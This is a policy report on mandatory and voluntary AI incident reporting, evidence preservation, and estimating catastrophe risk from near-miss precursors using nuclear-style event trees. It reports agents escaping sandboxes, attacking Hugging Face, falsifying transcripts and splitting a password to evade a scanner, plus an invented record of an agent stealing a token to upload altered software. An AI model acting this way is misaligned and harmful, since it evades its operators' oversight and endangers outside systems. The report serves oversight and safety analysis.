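Legal reporting duties mostly cover severe harm. Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA. Such duties can supply most of a regulator's information. By one estimate, 90 percent of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database come from manufacturers, who are required to report. But a duty limited to severe harm leaves out most events. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 percent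 did major harm.

Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, but US nuclear plants must report the failure of a safety function even if it had no consequences. International aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026).

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from its failures and punish the people responsible, because the two goals require opposite designs. People who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, and anonymous reports are a poor basis for holding anyone to account. An industry that wants both may need separate systems. Regulators may also avoid inviting reports that make their own work look bad, which is another reason for a different agency to collect them.

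Companies exploit unclear or narrow reporting rules. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or gave misleading answers. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems investigators had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies did not report such thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

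Evidence about one event may also be spread among several people. Air-traffic staff file 7 percent of the reports in the FAA's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and add details to another 7 percent that someone else also reported. With AI, the victim may know things that the developer does not, as Hugging Face did in July.

### Who has to report AI events

No binding AI rule required companies to report near misses in general as of April 2026, according to Gomez and colleagues. The main rules now cover the following:

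| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | How fast | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some cases of deception |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Only some cases of deception |
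| EU AI Act | Providers, to EU or national authorities | An incomplete first report is allowed, with details later | No, except some infringements of rights |
| US federal guidance | Organisations that train or test agents, to two federal centres | No deadline, because reports are voluntary | Yes |

The California deadlines are from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which adds that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The New York limit is from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois also has a reporting law, SB 315, which defines a critical safety incident the same way California and New York do.

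Members of the public can also report to California through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers must also give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal some dangers before an incident, depending on what the company chose to assess.

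Outsiders will see little of this information. The incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the versions that legislators and the governor receive may omit whatever a company calls a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The law bars the office from including anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity or national security (text on Counsel Stack). An analyst is therefore unlikely to learn enough from the annual report to estimate how often such events occur.

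The federal channel is the only one of the four that covers near misses in general. The October guidance asks companies to report voluntarily to two centres, one at NIST and one at the National Security Agency. NIST, like NASA in aviation, does not regulate the companies that report to it. The guidance also asks companies to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target.

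A separate federal duty to report cyberattacks is not yet in force. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure would have to report substantial attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The final rule was still awaiting White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

As of mid-October, the White House had also agreed to develop a reporting process for AI companies but had not yet done so. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, decided at its first meeting to create ways for companies to send "early warnings and systemized notifications" about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" (NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*). Most of the named examples are things that people do to a model. An agent that escaped without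 instructions would fall under "other issues" unless it also hacked someone.

The members did not discuss new laws at that meeting. But Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter that proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force has 120 days, until around February 2027, to report to the president. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said on 12 October that developers must tell the government when problems arise, and that officials would not simply wait for companies to say they had done their work (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

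### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

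Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a more tentative conclusion in July. They argued that only the clause on deception could apply, because the law's other clauses require harm. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions, and that the test had not been designed to elicit an attack on a real company. They considered the hardest requirement to meet to be that the event show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

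The case for deception became stronger after Snow spoke, when METR reported in late August that agents had found a way to falsify their transcripts. The question of catastrophic risk still depends on judgement. Snow's statement is also an official's interpretation of the law, not a court ruling.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the law puts the steps in the wrong order. A company may have to investigate to find out whether an agent was deceptive or an event showed greater risk, but a report is meant to prompt that investigation. Even when the law requires a report, the company has to supply little more than a date and a short summary. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

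### Voluntary or mandatory

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in May 2026 that near misses belong in voluntary information sharing. It gives several reasons:

- Broad mandatory rules would bury important reports under trivial ones.
- Vague rules would lead companies to report different things, so nobody could compare their reports.
- Companies share less when doing so could expose them to penalties, lawsuits or loss of a competitive advantage.
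- Short deadlines can force companies to report before they know what caused an event.
- Collecting reports does not give a government the staff to act on them.

The Forum has run such a scheme since March 2025 for Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no figures or examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how members used the agreement unclear.

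The research organisation GovAI takes the opposite view in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that sufficiently serious events require an independent investigation. It also makes recommendations on how to identify whose agent was responsible, which data developers must keep, and how to check that they fix failures and share the lessons. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports.

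The public learned of the 2026 incidents from companies, victims, researchers and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

Events in which an agent gets past a barrier are rare enough to write up, as US nuclear plants already do with harmless failures, so the Forum's point about volume is weak for them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA estimates that its voluntary incident form takes 30 minutes, including the time to gather information (Help Net Security, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, 2026). If an AI report took ten times as long, writing up the 30 to 80 or so cases counted at four leading AI companies between July and October would have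 taken 150 to 400 hours, at most about ten weeks' work for one person. Investigating them properly would take far longer, but companies need to do that anyway.

The point about trust is stronger, and aviation supports it. However, the people who report to NASA are mostly individuals protecting their careers, while an AI company also has to worry about its competitors. Partly for this reason, Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily. Only 23 of 800 railroads joined the railway scheme, which was voluntary. All six of the Forum's participating companies signed its agreement, but that does not commit them to report every near miss.

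Events in the summer of 2026 were a rough test of voluntary sharing. OpenAI staff knew about the forbidden internet access around 26 May, but Anthropic began searching its own tests only after the public disclosure in July. A private warning in May might have led other companies to check their sandboxes almost two months earlier. OpenAI may have shared something privately through the Forum, but there is no sign that it did.

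Definitions must be precise, as the Forum says, but a precise rule can still leave out serious events. Companies used the precisely worded exemption for encrypted data to avoid reporting serious thefts. A rule that requires reports only when somebody gets hurt similarly lets near misses go unreported.

Aviation also supports GovAI's position on independent investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, has no regulatory power, and companies cooperate partly to get access to its findings. METR's investigators depended on OpenAI's permission and, according to Mission Local, agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it handled the incident.

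The two proposals are partly compatible. A law could require short reports on a few well-defined kinds of near miss and leave the rest to voluntary sharing. Wei and Heim find a consensus that near-miss reports should not lead to punishment, so penalties could apply only to companies that hide or misreport an event. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed a similar mix of safe harbours and sanctions. A safe harbour could still let victims sue for damage, although companies might then report less. Some Forum members may accept a wider reporting duty, since OpenAI's leaders have called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

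Requiring companies to report the near misses they find also gives them a reason not to look. Arnold and Llerena note that companies required to report only what their risk assessments reveal have a similar reason to do fewer assessments, unless the law sets a minimum. The equivalent for near misses would be a minimum standard for monitoring agents and searching their logs. Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic reports for events that need no emergency response, and letting companies combine and anonymise reports. Combined reports would be less useful to analysts unless they still gave the number of attempts and runs.

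### Triggers that apply before harm

Some events are dangerous enough to report before anyone knows whether they have hurt somebody. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox or SARS. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. They would require an immediate report when a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when a model's weights are stolen or escape, or when a developer loses control of its model.

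They consider a trigger of this kind justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm. For instance, a developer might know that somebody had stolen its weights, but not that the thief later used them in an attack. The victims would know about the attack but not where the model came from. SB 53 counts a theft only once it has caused harm, and the developer may learn of that harm after everyone else.

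The full framework has eight criteria. One requires events that share a cause and occur within a set period to be assessed together, as EU financial rules do for related computer failures. Repeated blocked attempts to escape one sandbox could then count as a single serious problem. A near-miss criterion covers narrowly averted incidents that reveal a weakness in other systems. These lead to an alert rather than the full international response that the immediate triggers require.

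Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had followed, but a criminal with the same access could have caused a great deal of it.

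Under the framework, an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison, led to no action because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The first test is whether AI was a cause, and the other triggers are considered only after that. A real near miss could therefore be excluded while investigators were still establishing the cause, unless somebody reopened the case later. The researchers chose the ten incidents and judged the results themselves, and none of the ten was an escape from a developer's own tests.

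A rule requiring reports of "loss of control" might not have triggered a report on OpenAI's agents in time, because people can disagree about when control is lost. Arnold and Llerena think loss of control is too hard to prove to be a necessary condition for reporting. It would be easier to check whether an agent had reached a network that its operator had closed to it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had an incident to report by 26 May, and California's 15-day limit would have made the report due by 10 June, four weeks before agents started the message board that preceded the attack. The report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff had the same information and continued testing, but it would have given someone outside the company a chance to object.

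### Keeping the evidence

Investigators can examine only what a company has kept. The October federal guidance asks companies to preserve several kinds of evidence after a control incident, according to the National Law Review:

- **Model weights and intermediate checkpoints**, which are saved versions of the model from its training. Investigators need the exact version that misbehaved, because later training may change its behaviour.
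- **The test environment**, so that they can replay the event and change one condition at a time, as Anthropic and AISI did.
- **Sandbox and network logs**, which show what an agent did even if its own account is wrong.
- **Rejected actions and tool calls**, which show how often the agent tried something forbidden and how often a barrier stopped it.

The agencies also recommend timestamped, tamper-resistant logs that agents cannot access and that are detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning. They recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. The cross-check would have been relevant to METR's investigation, which relied heavily on one of the models that had carried out the attack.

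Transcripts can contain customers' private information, and participants at NIST's May workshop saw a tension between protecting it and preserving evidence, according to MeriTalk. The National Law Review's article, by a lawyer, advises companies to consider running investigations under counsel's direction so that legal privilege protects the findings. This is ordinary legal advice, but following it could keep the most useful analysis from other developers.

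The guidance's biggest weakness is that it asks companies to preserve evidence to the extent an investigation requires, but a company may not know for months that there is anything to investigate. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident with Opus 4.6. A company that starts saving evidence only after discovering an incident could already have lost most of it. Keeping records of high-risk runs for a year by default would have covered every delay in the published cases, except perhaps the first visa form, which may have gone unnoticed for 13 months. GovAI's proposal to specify what developers must keep could solve this if it also specified for how long.

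### A minimum near-miss record

Participants at the NIST workshop wanted common formats for documenting and reporting incidents (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). Many of the necessary fields could come from Arnold and Llerena's questions about the Hugging Face attack, which include how secure the sandbox was, what pressures the task created, how long detection took, and whether there had been earlier warnings, but do not cover exposure.

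The record below covers one invented event, in which an agent tries to upload altered software to a public library.

| Field | Entry for the invented event |
|---|---|
| Classification | Near miss for serious harm, and a control incident under the US guidance. No person or hidden text instructed the agent to do it |
| Dates | A faulty network rule opened a gap on 1 March. The agent tried to upload the software on 19 March at 14:32 |
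| Detection and response | A monitor raised an alarm at 14:50, and an engineer stopped the run at 15:05 |
| Model and safeguards | Unreleased model, checkpoint 7, with cyber classifiers off |
| Task | Repair a program without internet access. The task was impossible, and the agent had no command for giving up |
| Actions | The agent found somebody's access token on a public page, altered a software package and tried to upload it |
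| Barriers that failed | The network gateway let through 3 of the 9 runs that tried a forbidden address. The monitor flagged 1 of those 3, after the upload attempt |
| Barriers that held | The library required a second login step, which the agent could not complete. The gateway stopped the other 6 runs |
| Exposure | 12,000 runs and 30,000 agent-hours from 1 to 19 March, including 400 runs with impossible tasks |
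| Attempts | 9 runs, 8 of them with impossible tasks |
| How it could have been worse | Without the second login step, the package would have been public. It has 5,000 downloads a day, or about 200 in an hour |
| Related events | Two runs had read public web pages through the same gap, on 8 and 12 March |
| Evidence kept | Checkpoint, test environment, transcripts of all 9 runs and gateway logs, until March 2029 |
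| People notified | The library's operator and the token's owner, on 20 March |
| Fix | Engineers corrected the rule. In 20 replays, the gateway blocked every attempt |
| Still unknown | Whether the agent would have looked for another token |

The exposure and attempts fields make the event useful for estimating risk. Agents tried a forbidden address in 8 of 400 runs with impossible tasks, but in only 1 of the other 11,600. The gateway failed in 3 of the 9 runs that tested it. With so few runs, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent.

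The field for barriers that held is harder to fill in, because some of them belong to other people. In this case the company would have to ask the library whether its login check always applied or whether the account's owner had switched it on. If the check was optional, another stolen token might work.

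## Estimating the likelihood of catastrophe from precursors

If AI companies kept good near-miss records, an analyst could try the NRC's method on them, which is to score each event, add up the scores and divide by the time the record covers. Each score would be a conditional catastrophe probability, the probability that the event would have gone on to catastrophe, given what had already failed. The arithmetic is easy to apply to AI, but most of the probabilities it needs have not been estimated yet.

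Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, explain why adding scores works. The expected number of accidents is a sum over every possible sequence of events. Each sequence contributes the probability that it starts, multiplied by the probability that it then ends in an accident. Nobody can list all the sequences, so the method uses the observed events instead.

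Sequences that start often also appear often in the record, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate how often they start. But this works only if the record is fairly complete and the analyst can work out what would probably have happened next.

### From an escape to a catastrophe

The analyst must first define the catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a civilisation-scale disaster, asks assessors to define the event, the setting, the time span and the assumptions behind any probability. Here the event is an agent exceeding its operator's limits and causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, roughly California's threshold for catastrophic risk. The setting is tests and internal use at AI companies, and the period is one year. Estimating only the risk of human extinction would require more branches at the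 end of the event tree, and estimating the risk of deliberate misuse by criminals would require a different tree.

The event tree starts when an agent attempts an action it isn't allowed to take. Five barriers could then stop the attempt from leading to catastrophe. The failure probabilities in this table are invented, but the data in the last column are real.

| Barrier | Invented chance of failure | Data that exist |
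|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or permissions | 0.1 | Forbidden actions succeeded in 3 of 23 runs that tried them in one study, and in about half in another |
| Company's monitor and staff | 0.2 | Companies' replays of cases they already knew about |
| Agent stops by itself | 0.5 | Agents carried on in 13 of 22 audited incidents |
| Owners of the outside systems | 0.1 | Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but two organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not |
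| Limits on scale | 0.01 | None |

"Limits on scale" covers whatever keeps a break-in from becoming mass harm. The system the agent reached may be unimportant, emergency crews may respond in time, or the run may end.

Bouke found both sandbox figures in published evaluations. They differ by a factor of about four, and neither describes a particular company's sandbox. The figures on agents that carried on come from incident reports, so they probably overstate how often agents do so. No known event has tested the limits on scale.

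*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a method for cases where data are missing. The analyst starts with the distribution of outcomes from a comparable process, adds a small probability of a much worse outcome, and revises both as AI data arrive. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated delivery business in which robots replace human warehouse pickers. For the last barrier, the comparable process might be break-ins by human hackers, because records exist of how much damage those did. This would give a starting value, but it assumes that an agent loose on a network behaves like a hacker, which is one of the things the analyst wants to find out.

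The next step is to place an observed event on the tree. Suppose an agent gets out of its sandbox, a monitor raises an alarm and staff stop the run. Call this a caught escape. The sandbox has failed, so its probability no longer counts. The other four barriers keep their ordinary chances of failure, even though the monitor worked:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10^-4

Now suppose another agent gets out, nobody at the company notices, and it breaks into an outside system without the owner noticing either. It does no serious harm before its run reaches a time limit. Only the limits on scale have held, so this event scores 10^-2.

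Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier failures. For instance, the monitor's 0.2 would have to be its chance of missing an agent that has already got through a sandbox. A miss rate measured on ordinary runs can be used instead only if the two failures are independent.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the analyst finds ten caught escapes and two unnoticed break-ins in one year. These counts are invented too.

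10 × 10^-4 + 2 × 10^-2 = 0.021 expected catastrophes a year

This is about a 2 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in a year. The two break-ins account for 95 percent of it, much as a few events account for most of the nuclear totals. Even if every score were exact, two break-ins in a year is consistent with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 a year, so the total could be from about 0.003 to 0.07.

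The scores are not exact, and the count is probably incomplete:

| Assumption | Expected catastrophes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| As calculated | 0.021 | 2.1% |
| Unnoticed break-ins are ten times less dangerous | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Unnoticed break-ins are ten times more dangerous | 0.201 | 18% |
| The company detected only half the events | 0.042 | 4.1% |
| Event rates double every four months, one year later | 0.17 | 15% |
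| More dangerous, half undetected and doubling | 3.2 | 96% |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of about 1,000, although no single assumption in the table is extreme. Doubling the total to account for undetected events is not enough if agents hide their worst actions better than their minor ones.

The four-month doubling time is a guess. It is close to AISI's doubling time for the length of cyber tasks, but nobody has measured one for escapes. If escapes did double that often, the rate would be multiplied by eight in a year. The expected number of catastrophes during that year would be about 0.07, compared with 0.021 if the rate stayed constant.

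The record can also show that the event tree is wrong. On the invented figures, an escape becomes an unnoticed break-in with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one in 100. Twelve escapes should therefore produce about 0.12 unnoticed break-ins, and it would take about 200 escapes to expect two. The chance of seeing two or more among twelve escapes is below 1 percent. If the record does contain two, either the barriers are worse than the analyst thought, or they tend to fail together, or the company found only a small fraction of its escapes.

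If the barriers are worse, the caught escapes need higher scores. Two break-ins in 12 escapes would suggest that an escape has a one in six chance of leading to a break-in. Each of the ten caught escapes would then score about 0.0017, and the total would be 0.037. Nearly half of that would be double counting, because the break-ins already reflect how often escapes go further. Counting only the break-ins gives 0.02.

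### Updating one barrier from a few trials

Trials can improve a guess about a barrier. The standard tool is Bayesian updating, in which the analyst starts with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and adjusts it to the evidence. For a barrier that either holds or fails, a convenient prior works like a set of imagined earlier trials:

updated failure probability = (imagined failures + real failures) ÷ (imagined trials + real trials)

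In one evaluation that Bouke audited, 23 of 25 runs attempted a prohibited action and 3 of them carried it out. So the boundary failed 3 times in 23. Here are three analysts with different priors, and what each would conclude if the same failure rate appeared in ten times as many trials:

| Prior | Imagined trials | Before | After 3 failures in 23 | After 30 failures in 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
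| No idea, all values equally likely | 1 failure in 2 | 50% | 16% | 13% |
| Probably a good boundary | 1 failure in 100 | 1% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| Almost certainly a good boundary | 10 failures in 1,000 | 1% | 1.3% | 3.3% |

After 23 trials, the analysts' estimates still differ by a factor of 12, and so would any catastrophe estimates that include this barrier. After 230 trials, the factor is four. The 16 percent estimate from the analyst who began with no idea is also uncertain, with a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 32 percent.

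If the true failure rate were 1 percent, three or more failures in 23 trials would happen in fewer than one in 500 such experiments. The most confident analyst should therefore doubt either the prior or whether the trials tested the kind of boundary the prior describes. The second doubt is often reasonable, since a test designed to tempt agents may use a weaker sandbox than a company uses in its own work.

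Most barriers have far fewer trials. The software maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code in July provided one trial of one person. After that refusal, an analyst who had no idea how often maintainers accept such code would lower their estimate from 50 to 33 percent. One who began at 10 percent, with the confidence of ten imagined trials, would lower it to 9 percent. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a barrier fails at most once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

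The limits on scale have had no trials, so updating leaves the prior unchanged. Experts could supply that prior. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and the experts estimated a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). At a constant rate, this is about 4.4 percent a year. The estimate covers capabilities as well as harm, so it is not an estimate for the tree above. It is also an opinion about the whole outcome, so if an analyst set the probability of the last branch to reproduce it, the precursors would add no information about the overall level of risk.

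### Existing frameworks

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of the likelihood of AI catastrophe based on observed precursors. Researchers have built frameworks for estimating the risk, but these rely on a system's abilities or on experts' judgement.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the kind of analysis that nuclear engineers and NASA use. Assessors review a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how these could lead to harm, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They then assign each risk a band of likelihood and severity, often as wide as a factor of ten, and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

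When there is little evidence, bands show the uncertainty better than single numbers, but that uncertainty grows with each barrier along a path. If an analyst knows each of five barriers only to within a factor of ten either way, the product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 in the worst case, though errors in opposite directions would usually cancel some of this. The framework allows analysts to correct the estimates with results from tests and earlier deployments, so they could use precursors too.

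SaferAI, a research organisation, divides risk modelling into building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model and not a measure of risk. They compared five industries and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They doubt that today's AI systems can offer such guarantees, because developers train these systems without specifying how they work inside.

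SaferAI also has a six-step method for putting numbers on the scenarios, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Analysts choose scenarios by attacker, target and method, and use historical data to estimate how much harm such attacks do without AI. Experts, or language models standing in for them, then judge how much a model's test scores should raise each probability. A computer draws thousands of random values from these judgements to produce a range of yearly damage. SaferAI has applied the method to cyberattacks, where past attacks by criminals provide a baseline. Agents that escape by themselves have no such baseline, because nothing escaped from AI companies in this way before agents existed.

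A third approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the others. A network can represent barriers that fail for the same reason, and analysts can update it as incidents come in, so it probably suits precursor data best. But it requires many probabilities, such as 32 for a barrier that depends on five yes-or-no conditions, and analysts would have to guess most of them.

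According to Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, one reason nobody has used precursors is that the near-miss and precursor events that might stand in for the missing catastrophes "are not well documented". The July 2026 review *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* calls incident analysis in AI safety nascent. Companies may have private estimates, but in MIRI's essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer reports knowing of no major AI lab that had published anything like a concrete estimate of residual risk, the risk left after its safeguards.

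### Why the nuclear method may not transfer

Nuclear analysts can place events on a detailed risk model. The model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, about 21,700 basic failures and human errors, and over 10,000 pages of documentation. *The fair reward problem* (2019) notes that most other sectors lack such models. The AI tree above has only five barriers, and another analyst could have drawn it differently.

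Wheatley and colleagues give some reason to think a crude tree could still be useful. They argue for simplified models that apply to many reactors and give scores to the nearest order of magnitude. Outside the US they often had only a severity rating for each event, so they converted the ratings into rough probabilities. Their estimates for the US since 1980 and for western Europe and Canada were both around 10^-4 core damage accidents per reactor-year, similar to the figures from detailed models.

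Nuclear analysts could also compare their results with real accidents. Five reactors had suffered core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years, a rate of 3.3×10^-4 per reactor-year, with a 95 percent interval from 10^-4 to 10^-3. AI analysts have no such comparison for the whole tree. Jackson and colleagues suggest validating parts of a model with experiments, such as randomised trials of how much AI helps novice hackers. Experiments could also test a monitor or a sandbox, but not the limits on scale, because nobody can safely run that experiment.

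Barriers may also fail together, in which case multiplying their separate failure rates can greatly underestimate the chance that all of them fail. Analysts would have to check every pair of barriers for common causes, and the number of pairs grows from 10 with five barriers to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified.

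*The Missing Boundary* (2026) provides direct evidence of this problem in agents. It tested them with their constraints intact or weakened, and with an unsafe action available or not. When constraints were weakened and an unsafe action was available, agents exceeded their limits in 55 percent of runs. Bouke reports rates of no more than about 9 percent for the other three combinations. An analyst who measured the two conditions separately and added the results would have missed most of the risk.

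The same applies to groups of agents. If each of 1,000 independent agents has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does. Bouke shows that if their escapes depend on each other, this chance can be anywhere from 0.1 percent, when either all of them escape or none do, to 100 percent. Agents that run the same model on the same servers and share notes are clearly not independent, but that alone is not enough to tell where in this range the chance falls.

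One shared cause can dominate an estimated accident rate, even for nuclear reactors. For Japan, Korea and India together, Wheatley and colleagues estimated 13.5×10^-4 core damage accidents per reactor-year. About 90 percent of that came from seven reactors at two neighbouring plants, Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini, which the same earthquake and tsunami hit in 2011.

AI systems also change faster than anyone can collect data on them. Engineers can pool decades of experience from reactors of similar design, while an AI company may replace its best model within months. Successive Anthropic models behaved very differently in AISI's attack simulations, and a barrier's record against one model may similarly overstate or understate how well it will work against the next. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally wanted analysts to update risk models after important changes,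 such as the release of a much more capable model, and not only on fixed dates.

A harder problem is that agents, unlike pumps, can look for ways round barriers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system can discover and exploit failure modes unknown to its designers, so standard calculations of time between failures are not enough. An agent that splits a password in two to get it past a scanner has changed the scanner's failure rate, and the scanner's earlier successes are little help in estimating the new rate.

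Developers can accidentally make failures harder to detect. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. Training a model to stop failing tests for deception may teach it to pass the tests while still deceiving people. The number of recorded failures would then fall as the danger grew.

The best response is to test barriers against agents that are trying to defeat them. Researchers already do this in control evaluations, in which one team uses a model to attack a company's safeguards and another team defends them. If the attacking model is at least as capable as the deployed model and tries as hard as it can, the failure rate should be a cautious estimate for the deployed model, which might not be trying to defeat the safeguards at all. The estimate covers only the attacks that the attacking model found.

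Finally, some paths to catastrophe will be missing from the tree. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models failed to capture 30 percent of US precursors of non-negligible significance between 2000 and 2010. If the tree in the invented example also missed 30 percent of expected catastrophes, including them would raise the total from 0.021 to 0.030. If it missed 90 percent, the total would be 0.21. Nobody knows the missing share for AI, but it is probably larger than for nuclear power because the AI industry has less experience. Jackson and colleagues therefore think that many current methods give lower bounds on risk.

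Some bad outcomes may also have no initiating event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* notes that people could permanently lose meaningful control over their future through gradual changes in institutions, without any catastrophe of the specified kind. A record of escapes and break-ins would not show this gradual loss of control.

### Ranking events and safeguards without a probability

Defenders of precursor analysis can accept most of these objections and say that its main use is comparison. Wheatley and colleagues say that nuclear risk models in general are valuable mainly for their relative rather than absolute figures. A company that has had twelve incidents wants to know which to investigate first, which safeguard to fix and whether things are getting worse. Answering these questions may take less information than estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

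This defence works best for choices between safeguards. Suppose one analyst thinks that the limits on scale fail once in 100 times and another thinks once in 10,000, so their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe differ by a factor of 100. If a better monitor would stop twice as many escapes as a better sandbox at the same cost, both analysts should still choose the monitor, because the failure rate of the limits on scale multiplies the benefit of both options by the same factor. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about models that differ on the expected damage but rank the interventions in the same order.

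Companies can also set limits on the early part of the tree without knowing the rest. In the earlier example from Bouke's model, an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of escaping and a 0.9 percent chance of giving up on each attempt. An operator who accepts a 5 percent chance of escape can therefore allow the agent up to 68 attempts. This assumes the chances stay the same across attempts, which is doubtful for an agent that learns from its failures, but the operator can test the assumption.

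Ranking events is less reliable, though an event's rank is safe if its score is far from the others. In the invented example, unnoticed break-ins score 100 times as high as caught escapes, so they still rank higher if one of the scores is wrong by a factor of ten. If the break-in score is ten times too high and the escape score is ten times too low, the two tie.

The real events of 2026 are a better test. In the attack on Hugging Face, the sandbox and the staff failed, and the agents' own restraint mostly failed, but the owner of the outside system noticed and cut off access. With the invented figures, the attack scores 0.1 × 0.01, or 10^-3. An intrusion that the victim never noticed would score 10^-2 if the agent also carried on. A quiet break-in by a single agent would therefore rank above an attack by 700 agents.

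That is hard to believe, because 700 cooperating agents with administrator access could probably do more damage than one. If their number made the limits on scale 20 times as likely to fail, the Hugging Face attack would score 0.02 and come first. The order therefore depends on the one barrier for which there are no data. The 20 incomplete visa applications are much easier to rank below both, because incomplete forms have no plausible route to mass death. The method can separate serious events from trivial ones, as a careful reader of the reports could, but it cannot yet rank the serious ones.

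Errors in detection and scoring don't distort the trend in risk as long as they stay constant. If a company always detects half its escapes and always scores them ten times too high, its estimate of the proportional change from one year to the next will still be correct. But suppose a company records 40 escapes in one year, each with a true score of 10^-3, and 20 the next year, each with a true score of 5×10^-3 because the new model is better at breaking into other systems. The expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.04 to 0.1, but an analyst who kept the old score would report a fall to 0.02.

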